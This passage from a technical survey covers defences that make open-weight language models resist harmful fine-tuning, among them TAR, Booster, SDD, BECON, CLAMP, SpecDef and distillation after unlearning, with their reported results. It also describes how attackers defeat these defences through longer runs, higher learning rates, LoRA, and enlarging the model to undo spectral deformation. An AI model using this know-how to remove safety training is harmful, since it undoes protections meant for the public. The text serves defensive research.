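Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that MLAC and SOPHON transferred poorly to a language model with 8 billion weights. Their adapted version of SOPHON left general knowledge close to random guessing, and the adapted MLAC lost much of it. Their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has two stages. It first suppresses the malicious knowledge by moving the hidden states of malicious text to random targets. It then trains against simulated attacks with the loss

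L = λ E[L_TR(θ_K)] + L_LM(θ) + ‖h(x_ben) − h₀(x_ben)‖²

L_LM is the ordinary prediction error on benign text, and the last term keeps the hidden states of that text close to those from the first stage. L_TR is the penalty on the attacked copy. For dangerous knowledge, it is the negative entropy of the predicted next token:

L_TR = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, log(128,256) or about 11.8, when all the tokens in this model's vocabulary are equally likely. Minimising L_TR therefore trains the attacked copy to spread its probability more evenly over the tokens.

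The choice of penalty mattered because −L_mal was easy to minimize without stopping the attack. The outer loop made the malicious loss very high in the first few steps of each simulated attack, but the copy then recovered quickly. With the entropy penalty, the copy eventually remained uncertain throughout the attack.

TAR used 64-step attacks with full fine-tuning and two learning rates. For biology, the training data came from two collections of malicious text, and some attacks used benign text first. TAR computed the penalty at several points during each attack, so one 64-step attack also served as a set of shorter ones. Even with the first-order shortcut, training ran on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

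Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the model in 24 to 26 ways per subject, usually for 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. They measured benign accuracy on MMLU, leaving out the subjects related to the malicious one, and malicious accuracy on WMDP.

| Subject | Benign, undefended | Benign, TAR | Malicious, undefended | Malicious, TAR at release | Malicious, TAR after attacks | Malicious, RMU after attacks |
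|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Computer security | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

TAR resisted these attacks much better than RMU, but benign accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Reducing λ from 4 to 1 in the biology test recovered 7.8 points of benign accuracy but also raised malicious accuracy after the attacks to 39.9 per cent. Resistance varied between attacks and was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

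A score near 25 per cent may mean that an attack broke the model, rather than that the model resisted learning the task. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when malicious accuracy stayed low after an attack, benign accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because the attacker has to keep the model useful.

Harmless fine-tuning worked in a small test. Training the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its accuracy on the malicious task rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent.

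TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. For this task, the penalty is lower when the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the protected model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original. Even without that fine-tuning, the protected model was less safe and less capable than the original. It complied with 31.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 14.7 per cent, and its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1.

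### Booster and the size of the first step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, penalise progress instead of the final result. (This is a different group from the one that developed Gradient Immunity.) Booster simulates one malicious step and adds a penalty for how far the malicious loss falls:

R = L_mal(θ) − L_mal(θ′)

where θ′ stands for the weights after the step. For a small step θ′ = θ − η∇L_mal(θ), this difference is approximately η‖∇L_mal(θ)‖². The penalty therefore reduces the gradient that the attacker will use, much as GSU tries to do through individual gates.

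In the two-weight example, the exact gradient of this penalty would lower u by 0.18, as before, but raise w by 0.18. Raising w reduces the penalty because a model that can already do part of the malicious task has less left to learn, so its loss falls less. Booster therefore also needs ordinary safety training alongside the penalty to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues developed Booster for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. They reported that it made fine-tuned models less harmful while still letting them learn their intended tasks. Booster did poorly when Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside their own defence in *SDD*, using Llama2-7b, which has 7 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, none of the Booster-trained model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating. After fine-tuning on ten malicious examples, 66.7 per cent did, compared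 with 56.7 per cent for the undefended model.

### Making malicious training ruin the model

A defender can also make TAR's side effect the main goal, and try to ensure that learning the malicious task destroys the model's other abilities, rather than try to prevent that learning. Zloczower and colleagues call this strategy self-destruction. The name is confusing because Henderson and colleagues called their own models "self-destructing", although their method, MLAC, tries to prevent the malicious learning itself.

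When the malicious task needs broad competence, a loss of general ability counts as a successful defense, because an attacker has little use for a model that complies with requests but can no longer write coherent sentences or working code. This strategy protects less against narrow tasks, such as sorting cars by model.

CTRAP uses the two-level objective but measures its penalty on benign text. It simulates one malicious step and trains the resulting copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token:

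L = L_align(θ) + λ L_error(θ − η∇L_mal(θ))

L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, and L_error is low when the copy produces the error token. If later malicious training moves the weights in a similar direction, ordinary conversation should break down as well. But when Zloczower and colleagues continued such training for three epochs, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 12 of their CTRAP runs.

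SEAM creates a similar link without simulating an attack. One small malicious step changes the benign loss by approximately

−η ∇L_ben · ∇L_mal

where the dot stands for the dot product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and malicious training also improves benign performance. SEAM trains them to oppose each other. With gradients of (−0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), for example, the product is −0.8, so a malicious step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the benign loss by about 0.08. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the malicious loss directly. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM.

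A defender who avoids the inner loop still needs second derivatives, because changing the angle between two gradients requires knowing how each one varies with the weights. The link can also be relied on only near the released weights, because nothing keeps the gradients opposed once the attacker has moved away.

### SDD: irrelevant answers

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) needs neither simulated attacks nor second derivatives. Chen and colleagues paired about 8,000 harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with bullying a child, for example, might come with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They used a second model to reject pairs in which the answer was too closely related to the prompt, then fine-tuned on the rest in the usual way:

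L_SDD = −log p(irrelevant answer | harmful prompt)

They argue that an attacker has to make harmful answers more likely than the model's original ones. In an ordinary chatbot, the original answers are refusals, so the attacker loses only refusals. After SDD, the original answers are well-written and informative, so making them less likely should damage the model's ability to write such answers in general. This step is uncertain, because a model could learn to stop giving the Rowling biography in response to a harmful request and still give it to someone who asks about Rowling.

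The protected version of Llama2-7b-chat scored 47.0 per cent on MMLU at release. Malicious fine-tuning lowered its score to 29.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while fine-tuning on ordinary conversations raised it to 49.1 per cent. After training on 100 malicious examples, none of the protected model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 80 per cent of the undefended model's, though answers with lower ratings could still be harmful.

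The fall in MMLU accuracy is weaker evidence that SDD works as intended than it appears, because Chen and colleagues did not report the undefended model's MMLU score after the same malicious fine-tuning. If that training also lowered the undefended model's score, SDD would account for only part of the fall.

### The cost to an innocent user

A defence that damages the model in response to certain gradients will do so even when the person fine-tuning it means no harm. A hospital might break a protected model by fine-tuning it on medical papers, a few of which overlap with the malicious data. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users of TAR would have to keep malicious examples out of their training data. This may be difficult for anyone with a large collection of documents, especially if the defender does not publish the malicious data.

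People who train on harmful prompts for good reasons face a more direct problem. Suppose a company wants its SDD-protected chatbot to refuse such prompts politely instead of changing the subject. Training it to do so would make the original, irrelevant answers less likely, and SDD is designed to ruin the model when that happens. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but they created a version of SDD that begins each irrelevant answer with a refusal, which gives such a company less reason to retrain.

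The successful tests with economics texts and ordinary conversations show that harmless training can be safe when its data is far from the malicious task. The risk is greater for biologists, security researchers and others whose legitimate work is close to that task.

### Short simulations and real attacks

Resistance can last well beyond the number of steps simulated in training. MLAC trained against 16 steps and resisted up to 1,000, and TAR trained against 64 and usually resisted 500. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer protection. But the training objective has no term for steps after K, so resistance to longer attacks is an experimental finding that may not hold for another model or attack.

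Small details of an attack, such as the order of its data, can matter as well as its length. Because of a software error in the first release of TAR, the test attacks used only data orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After correcting the error, Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection was still consistent for 500 steps but varied with the data order at 1,000.

They also found that an early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined benign and malicious training data. Malicious accuracy after these attacks was 58.7 per cent, and adding a similar attack to the simulations reduced it to 29.7 per cent. The defender can repair a known weakness, but the result shows how much the protection depends on which attacks the defender has thought of. Later, Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they changed the attacker's data, learning rate or starting weights,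 and Zloczower and colleagues found it when they let attacks run for longer.

Simulating longer and more varied attacks takes a lot of compute because the defender has to repeat them for every update, whereas an attacker who trains for longer runs the extra steps only once. TAR's 750 updates required 48,000 steps of simulated attack, 96 times as many as one 500-step attack. Extending each simulation to 500 steps would raise the total to 375,000. The first-order shortcut would also become less reliable, because it applies the attacked copy's gradient to the starting weights, and the copy would end up further from them.

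## Changing how fast the malicious task can be optimised

A defender who trains against simulated attacks has to guess how long the real attacker will train. Other methods try to avoid this guess by reshaping the loss on the malicious task so that any attacker using gradient descent should need a very large number of steps.

### Curvature and the condition number

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and the Hessian records it in every direction. A loss with two weights can be drawn as a bowl:

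L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The lowest point is at (0, 0), and the gradient is (100x, y). The Hessian has curvatures of 100 along x and 1 along y, so the bowl is steep along x and shallow along y. One training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, x moves further from zero with every step and training diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 per cent per step. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress in the shallow direction.

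The condition number κ expresses this imbalance:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian. In a bowl, these are simply the largest and smallest curvatures, so κ is 100 here. If κ is 1, the bowl is round, the gradient points straight away from the lowest point, and one step of the right length is enough.

For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with η = 1/σ_max satisfies

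‖w_t − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

where w_t is the position after t steps and w\* is the lowest point. This guarantees a tenfold reduction in squared distance within 22 steps if κ = 10, within 230 steps if κ = 100 and within 2,302 steps if κ = 1,000. The guaranteed number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ.

### Raising κ for one task and lowering it for another

Zheng and colleagues based their immunization method on this bound. They analysed an attacker who trains a linear probe with squared error, because the loss is then exactly a bowl. They also assumed that the frozen part of the network only multiplies its input by a matrix θ. If X contains the attacker's inputs, one per row, the Hessian is, up to a constant,

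H(θ) = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

K describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The benign and malicious data have different matrices K but share the same θ, so the defender looks for a θ that gives the malicious task a large κ and the benign task a small one.

Suppose each input has two features and K is diagonal, with entries 1 and 16 for the benign data and 4 and 1 for the malicious data. The condition numbers κ are then 16 and 4. If θ multiplies the first feature by 4, the entries become 16 and 16 for the benign data and 64 and 1 for the malicious data. The benign κ falls to 1 and the malicious κ rises to 64. This works because the two kinds of data vary most in different directions. If both had entries 1 and 16, their condition numbers would be equal whatever θ did.

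The labels do not appear in H(θ), so the defender needs only unlabelled malicious inputs. But like non-transferable learning, the method cannot separate two tasks that use the same inputs.

Training minimises the benign loss plus two penalties:

R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σᵢ²), for the benign Hessian

R_ill = 2/(average of σᵢ² − σ_min²), for the malicious Hessian

R_well is zero when all the singular values are equal. R_ill falls as the smallest singular value drops further below the average. In the example, R_well falls from 63.75 to zero and R_ill from 0.27 to 0.001. R_ill would also fall if all the singular values grew by the same factor, which would leave κ unchanged. But Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty, suitably rescaled, moves κ in the intended direction, provided that the relevant singular value is unique. The proof covers each penalty separately,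 not training that combines both with the benign loss, so the defender has to balance them by experiment.

If θ is invertible, the change loses no information, so a new last layer can reach the same loss as before on both the benign and malicious tasks. The defence only slows the optimisation of the malicious task.

### Results on linear models and image classifiers

The first test used records of house sales with 79 features. The benign task was to predict lot size, and the malicious one was to predict the sale price of houses in other zoning categories. The table shows how many times larger or smaller each condition number became, averaged over five runs. The last column is the average ratio of the malicious change to the benign one.

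| Method | Malicious κ | Benign κ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | × 90.0 | × 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | × 7.1 | × 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Direct optimisation of both κ | × 1.5 | × 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Both penalties | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | 356.2 |

Using R_ill alone made both tasks harder to learn. The full method made probes converge more slowly on the malicious task and faster on the benign one. However, a high ratio does not always mean that the malicious task became much harder, since direct optimisation scored 92.6 mostly by making the benign task easier and hardly affected the attacker.

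The second test used handwritten digits. Recognising each digit was a separate task, which gave 90 pairs of benign and malicious tasks. The full method met the researchers' standard for success on every pair, while direct optimisation failed on 32. On average, the malicious κ rose 6.3-fold and the benign κ fell to 0.15 times its original value.

Real image classifiers are not linear, so the theory does not apply to them exactly, but Zheng and colleagues still tested the method on the last two blocks of ResNet-18 and the last block of a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet. The malicious tasks were the car task from the introduction and Country211, which involves identifying the country where a photograph was taken.

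| Network and malicious task | Malicious κ | Benign κ | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% | 83.2% |

Probes learned to recognise cars more slowly on these networks than on those protected by the other methods. But even if learning time grew in proportion to the condition number κ, the attacker on ResNet-18 would need only 2.4 times as many steps for the car task. The defence also reduced accuracy on ImageNet by six points. The condition numbers are rough estimates because, to save memory, the researchers calculated them from groups of 100 images, which can vary in at most 100 of ResNet-18's 512 feature directions.

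The experiments tested only linear probes. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the κ measured at release would no longer describe the attacker's problem after the first few steps.

### Why a large κ does not force slow learning

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, objects that the bound is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so learning can be much faster than the bound suggests. In the bowl, someone who starts at (1, 0) reaches the lowest point in one step of size 1/σ_max, however large κ is. Even someone who starts at (0, 1), in the shallow direction, reduces the squared distance tenfold in 115 steps, half as many as the bound allows.

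Distance to the optimum is also a poor measure of the attacker's progress. Starting from (1, 1), where the loss is 50.5, one step at η = 0.01 moves the weights to (0, 0.99) and reduces the loss by 99 per cent, to 0.49. The squared distance falls by only about half. If most of the malicious task can be learned along steep directions, the attacker may have a useful model long before reaching the optimum.

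The gradient differs between these cases, with length 100 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). A defender who wants slow learning therefore needs to check the gradient at the released weights as well as the curvature.

### BECON: smaller gradients and a larger κ

The same paper proposes a method called BECON, which adds small malicious gradients to the goal of a large κ. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on how much of the malicious task the attacker still has to learn. After t steps, the gap between the current malicious loss and its lowest possible value is at least

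(1 − 1/κ)^p × (initial gap) − (weighted sum of squared gradient lengths)

where p is t or 3t, depending on the learning rate. For example, if κ is 1,000, the first term is still at least 74 per cent of the initial gap after 100 steps. But large gradients can make the second term so big that the limit says nothing. Slow learning is guaranteed only if κ is large and the gradients stay small.

A small gradient can mean that the model has nearly learned the malicious task, since the gradient is zero at the lowest point of the loss, or that the model is on a plateau, a flat region far from that point. According to one of the paper's lemmas, the gap between the current loss and its minimum is at most the squared gradient length divided by 2σ_min. For a gradient of length 0.01, this upper bound is 0.00005 if σ_min is 1 and 0.5 if σ_min is 0.0001.

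The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that the attacker computes each gradient on the whole dataset. Neither is usually true of language models. It also assumes that the gradients stay small throughout the attack, but BECON's training controls them only near the released weights.

The first addition to the training loss is a plateau term:

L_plateau = Σ wᵢ[ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ′)], with θ′ = θ − ρ∇L_mal/‖∇L_mal‖

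where ℓᵢ is the loss on malicious example i and θ′ is the result of one simulated malicious step of length ρ. Like Booster, BECON penalises the fall in loss during this step. The weights wᵢ give more influence to examples whose losses change most. For small ρ and equal weights, the term is approximately ρ‖∇L_mal‖, so reducing it flattens the malicious loss around the released model.

The second addition raises κ without computing the full Hessian. BECON divides each batch of malicious examples into groups and computes one average gradient, g_k, per group. It then minimises

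L_κ = λ₂ min ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max ‖g_k‖²

In a common approximation of the Hessian, the largest squared length gives a lower limit for σ_max and the smallest gives an upper limit for σ_min. For example, if the squared lengths range from 0.04 to 4, the approximate κ is at least 100. The estimate covers only one direction per group, a tiny fraction of the directions in a language model. The two additions also partly conflict, because the second enlarges one group's gradient while the first shrinks the gradient of the batch.

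### How long BECON's protection lasts

An ablation test supports the objection to relying on κ alone. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 20 per cent of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. Afterwards, 23.9 per cent of the undefended model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Adding only the κ term to the safety training reduced this to 20.1 per cent, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4 per cent, and adding both reduced it to 3.7 per cent. The model with both terms also solved 15.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 10.9 per cent for the undefended model.

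In a harder test, the attacker had the weights and used LoRA to train only on harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

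BECON gave the best protection for the first ten epochs, but most of its benefit was gone by 50 epochs. A higher learning rate also weakened the protection. With five epochs of training, raising the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased harmful answers from 1.0 to 34.3 per cent, and at 5 × 10⁻⁴ they reached 54.8 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, whose limit weakens with more steps and a higher learning rate. The researchers conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

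Protection modestly reduced accuracy on benign benchmarks, from 45.7 to 45.1 per cent on MMLU and from 76.3 to 71.7 per cent on ARC-Easy, a test of elementary science. The protected model could still be trained on harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate than the original model at sorting news articles (88.5 against 84.1 per cent) but less accurate at mathematics (16.0 against 18.2 per cent).

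BECON also strengthened an unlearning method, NPO, on the WMDP biology questions. Zephyr-7B started at 26 per cent accuracy both with NPO alone and with BECON added. Three epochs of relearning raised accuracy to 51 per cent with NPO alone but left it at 26 per cent with BECON. When the attacker had 60 examples, accuracy reached 63 per cent with NPO alone and 36 per cent with BECON. This shows useful resistance to a small attack, but other tests used far more relearning data.

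### CLAMP: limiting the total distance

An attacker who keeps training will eventually overcome a defence that only slows learning. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) makes this criticism of condition-number methods, whose protection is not guaranteed to last. It instead proposes shaping the malicious loss so that training gets stuck at a local minimum where the model is still bad at the malicious task.

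CLAMP, which Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, introduced, also aims to stop progress during long runs. It trains the model so that each malicious update is smaller than the one before. If u_t is the update at step t, the aim is

‖u_{t+1}‖ ≤ c‖u_t‖, with c < 1

The remaining updates are then no longer than the terms of a geometric series, so after step K the weights can move a further distance of at most

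c‖u_K‖/(1 − c)

however long the attacker continues. If the last simulated update has length 0.01 and c = 0.9, the remaining distance is at most 0.09. A limit on distance also limits how much the malicious loss can fall, as long as the slope stays bounded. The defender can therefore simulate a short attack and estimate the progress of an endless one.

Successful training also takes smaller steps as it nears a solution, so shrinking updates alone are not enough to stop the attacker. In the bowl, training that starts at (0, 1) with η = 0.01 makes a first update of length 0.01, and each later update is 0.99 times as long as the one before. These updates add up to 1, the distance to the lowest point. The attacker fails only if the total distance is too short to reach a useful malicious model. CLAMP therefore also minimises the attacker's predicted improvement over infinitely many steps. Another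 penalty encourages high curvature along the directions in which malicious training moves, without computing the Hessian.

Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning runs on image classifiers, image generators and language models while preserving performance on benign tasks and the ability to retrain on them. However, the guarantee is local, and how fast the updates shrink depends on the training settings. In the bowl, for instance, each update along y is 1 − η times the previous one, where η is the learning rate. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests in which changing the attacker's data or training settings weakened both CLAMP and condition-number immunization.

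### Spectral deformation: the same outputs with extreme curvature

The most direct way to obstruct gradient descent is to make the steepest direction so steep that no workable learning rate remains. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. Several of RepNoise's developers also worked on SpecDef.

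SpecDef uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

θ = UΣVᵀ

The matrices U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which say how strongly the layer stretches its input in each of these directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α to get Σ̃, then adds a layer that reverses the change:

θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, so Cθ′ = θ

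If a layer has singular values of 3 and 1 and α is 1,000, the new layer has singular values of 3,000 and 1. The compensating layer multiplies the enlarged component by 0.001, so the model gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding errors.

The network responds very differently to training. The compensating layer now receives inputs up to 1,000 times larger, so a small change to its weights has a much larger effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network. The attacker has to reduce the learning rate to keep training stable, but then the other weights hardly move. If the rate is low enough, the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. Many language models already fail to learn at rates below about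 10⁻⁶.

The method needs no malicious data and no training. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds. In tests with α as high as one billion, accuracy on four general benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point.

### Measured resistance and its cost

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first was a model whose biological knowledge had been suppressed by an unlearning method, and the attacker tried to restore it. The second was an ordinary chatbot, which the attacker trained to give harmful answers. Each run stopped when the score passed 60 per cent or training diverged, which they defined as perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) doubling. The table gives averages over three runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

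| α | Biology: steps | Final accuracy | Diverged | Harmful answers: steps | Final score | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 120 | 61.6% | None | 293 | 61.9% | None |
| 1,000 | 176 | 42.4% | Some | 33 | 67.4% | Some |
| 10,000 | 13 | 20.4% | All | 13 | 61.7% | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 21.6% | All | 10 | 4.3% | All |

When α was large enough, the model collapsed under attack instead of learning slowly. The biology runs with α = 10,000 diverged at all five learning rates the researchers tried. Stopping the model from learning to give harmful answers required a larger α. At α = 10,000, the average harmfulness score still reached 61.7 per cent, and the runs ended after 13 steps instead of 293.

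A moderate α can therefore help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable. They saw the same effect on GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an undefended model took 580 steps to pass 60 per cent. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 16 steps with a score of 67 per cent, though some diverged. With α = 10,000, all runs diverged.

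Training algorithms that adjust to curvature did not get around the defence when α was large. Muon, the most effective of the three tested, learned faster at α = 1,000 than it did on the undefended model, but diverged in every run at α = 100,000. SpecDef also worked on an image generator from which an earlier method had removed nudity. After LoRA fine-tuning, a detector found nudity in an average of 119 of 205 pictures from the undefended model, 62 from the model protected with IMMA and none from the model protected with SpecDef.

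SpecDef's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless training. It changes the curvature for every dataset, so the released model meets the requirement for benign performance but not for benign retraining. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could link particular singular values to particular kinds of data, which is similar to the aim of condition-number immunization.

### The limit theorem

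The same paper proves that this kind of defence cannot stop a knowledgeable attacker. Its first result concerns changes that leave a network's outputs the same but can make its curvature arbitrarily large. In networks with bounded inputs and reasonably smooth components, such changes have to act through the weight matrices. The second result limits the cost of undoing them. If M is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, an attacker can reduce it to

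M^(1/r)

by training a model about r times as large. With M equal to one million, a model twice as large brings the value down to 1,000, and one three times as large brings it down to 100. A defender who squares M only doubles the size that the attacker needs. The attacker's cost is therefore linear in model size but grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

Rosati and colleagues confirmed that fast learning returned once they enlarged the model in this way. They used SmolLM2-360M, a small chatbot whose refusals they could undo in ten training steps before the defence. After they altered all of its layers, restoring fast learning took a model about four times as large for α = 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. At the largest α, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which many home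 computers could handle. Tenfold growth would take a model from 20 billion weights to 200 billion, which would put the attack out of reach for many individuals but not for a well-funded organisation.

The theorem covers SpecDef and any other method that preserves the outputs and slows training by enlarging singular values. Rosati and colleagues also conclude that any method designed to maximise malicious training time is open to the same attack. This broader claim depends on ruling out other ways to slow training. They argue that bad local minima are rare and hard to find, that random noise can help training escape them, and that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for new tasks. These arguments give reason to doubt methods such as CLAMP and the trap, but they come from earlier research and are not part of the proof. Flattening the malicious loss has a different weakness,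 because a flatter loss allows a higher learning rate. BECON's results at higher learning rates fit this argument.

The theorem does not rule out defences that remove the capability itself or, like selective knowledge distillation, change what the network computes from malicious inputs. If the capability has been removed, an attacker who restores normal learning speed still has to teach the model the malicious task. Rosati and colleagues also leave open the possibility of protection through hardware or encryption. They consider SpecDef useful against accidents in which nobody is trying to undo the defence, such as a customer unintentionally removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

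## Distilling a suppressed model into a new network

SpecDef leaves a model's capabilities in its weights and only makes those weights hard to train. A defender can instead try to remove the malicious capability by training the model to behave exactly like a baseline trained on filtered data. In the experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an already trained model that copied the baseline's outputs almost perfectly still relearned the malicious task quickly, while a new network that copied the same outputs learned it about as slowly as the baseline.

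### Two students with the same outputs

The researchers chose tasks that are easy to separate. In the language experiment, English was the benign task and Korean stood in for the malicious one. They trained a network with 100 million weights on one billion tokens of each language, and a baseline of the same design on one billion English tokens alone. The arithmetic experiment used networks with 300 million weights, with addition and subtraction as the benign task and multiplication and division as the malicious one.

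The baseline then served as the teacher for two students. One student was the network that had already learned both tasks, and the other started with random weights. Both trained on text from both tasks to minimise

L = E[KL(p_baseline ‖ p_student)]

where each p is a probability distribution over the next token. The loss fell close to zero for both students, so they predicted Korean about as badly as a network that had never seen any.

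The researchers then fine-tuned the baseline and both students on malicious data for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic). They repeated each attack with ten learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and used the attacker's best result at each checkpoint. The student that could once do the malicious task regained the ability quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned the task at close to the baseline's speed. The same gap appeared at every learning rate.

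The two-weight network from the discussion of release scores shows how this can happen. Its output is wu, and the attacker wants an output of 1. Suppose a trained network has w = 0.5 and u = 2, so it outputs 1, and is then trained to copy a baseline that outputs 0. If the training steps are very small, w² and u² shrink by equal amounts, so u² − w² stays constant. The table compares this network with a new one that starts with small weights. The attack is one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

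| | Starting w and u | w and u after copying the baseline | Output after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.5 and 2 | 0 and 1.94 | 0.375 |
| New network | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.17 | 0.003 |

Both networks end up outputting zero. Training reduces w to zero in the trained one but leaves u almost unchanged, so the attacker only has to restore w. In a real network, u corresponds to many weights, and random weights hinder the attacker mainly because they compute few useful features, not because they are small.

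Ordinary unlearning has to guess how a model without the capability would behave. The trained student was given the right answer for every token and still was not resistant, so better guesses cannot make an unlearned model resistant if training changes only its outputs.

### Unlearn-and-distill

A defender who had a filtered-data baseline could simply release it. In practice, the teacher has to be a model that an unlearning method has suppressed. The researchers call the resulting procedure unlearn-and-distill:

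1. Apply an unlearning method to the trained model until it does badly on the malicious task and still does well on the benign one. This needs a small labelled sample of each.
2. Create a student with the same design and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the suppressed model's predictions on the original pretraining data. This data still includes the malicious part, and nobody has to label it.

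The student copies its suppressed teacher on every input, so the protection depends on the teacher's outputs containing nothing useful for the malicious task. Selective knowledge distillation, the image-classifier defence, instead gave malicious inputs an artificial target.

The researchers tried three ways to suppress the teacher. One was RMU, which redirects the hidden states of malicious text. The other two, Gradient Difference (GradDiff) and Maximising Entropy (MaxEnt), act on the model's predictions:

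L_GradDiff = L_ben − L_mal

L_MaxEnt = L_ben + L_uniform

L_ben and L_mal are the usual prediction errors, and L_uniform is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's predictions on malicious text are from giving every token the same probability.

In the language experiment, the original model's loss was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. GradDiff raised these to 5.08 and 35.1, and MaxEnt raised them to 4.99 and 12.4. A model that spread its probability evenly over 256,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary size in this experiment, would have a loss of about 12.5, so MaxEnt made the model almost completely uncertain about Korean. GradDiff made it confidently wrong, with a typical probability for the correct token of less than one in a quadrillion.

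GradDiff was also sensitive to its settings. In arithmetic, raising the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

With all three methods, the distilled student relearned the malicious task more slowly than its teacher. Some students came close to the filtered-data baseline, which is about the best that removal can achieve. In arithmetic, the attack raised even the baseline to about 50 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division.

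### Why the teacher's quality matters

RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, and its teacher was also the worst. Before unlearning, the model scored 87.5 per cent on benign problems and 86.8 per cent on malicious ones. RMU reduced these scores to 62 and 6.8 per cent, while MaxEnt reduced them to 80 and 1.3 per cent. The RMU student still resisted relearning better than its teacher.

A teacher's accuracy can understate how much a student can learn from it, because the student trains on all of the teacher's output probabilities, not just its top answer. A teacher that ranked the correct answer second on every multiplication problem would score zero, but its student could still learn a great deal about multiplication. MaxEnt avoids this by training the teacher toward uniform probabilities, at least on text that resembles the defender's proxy data.

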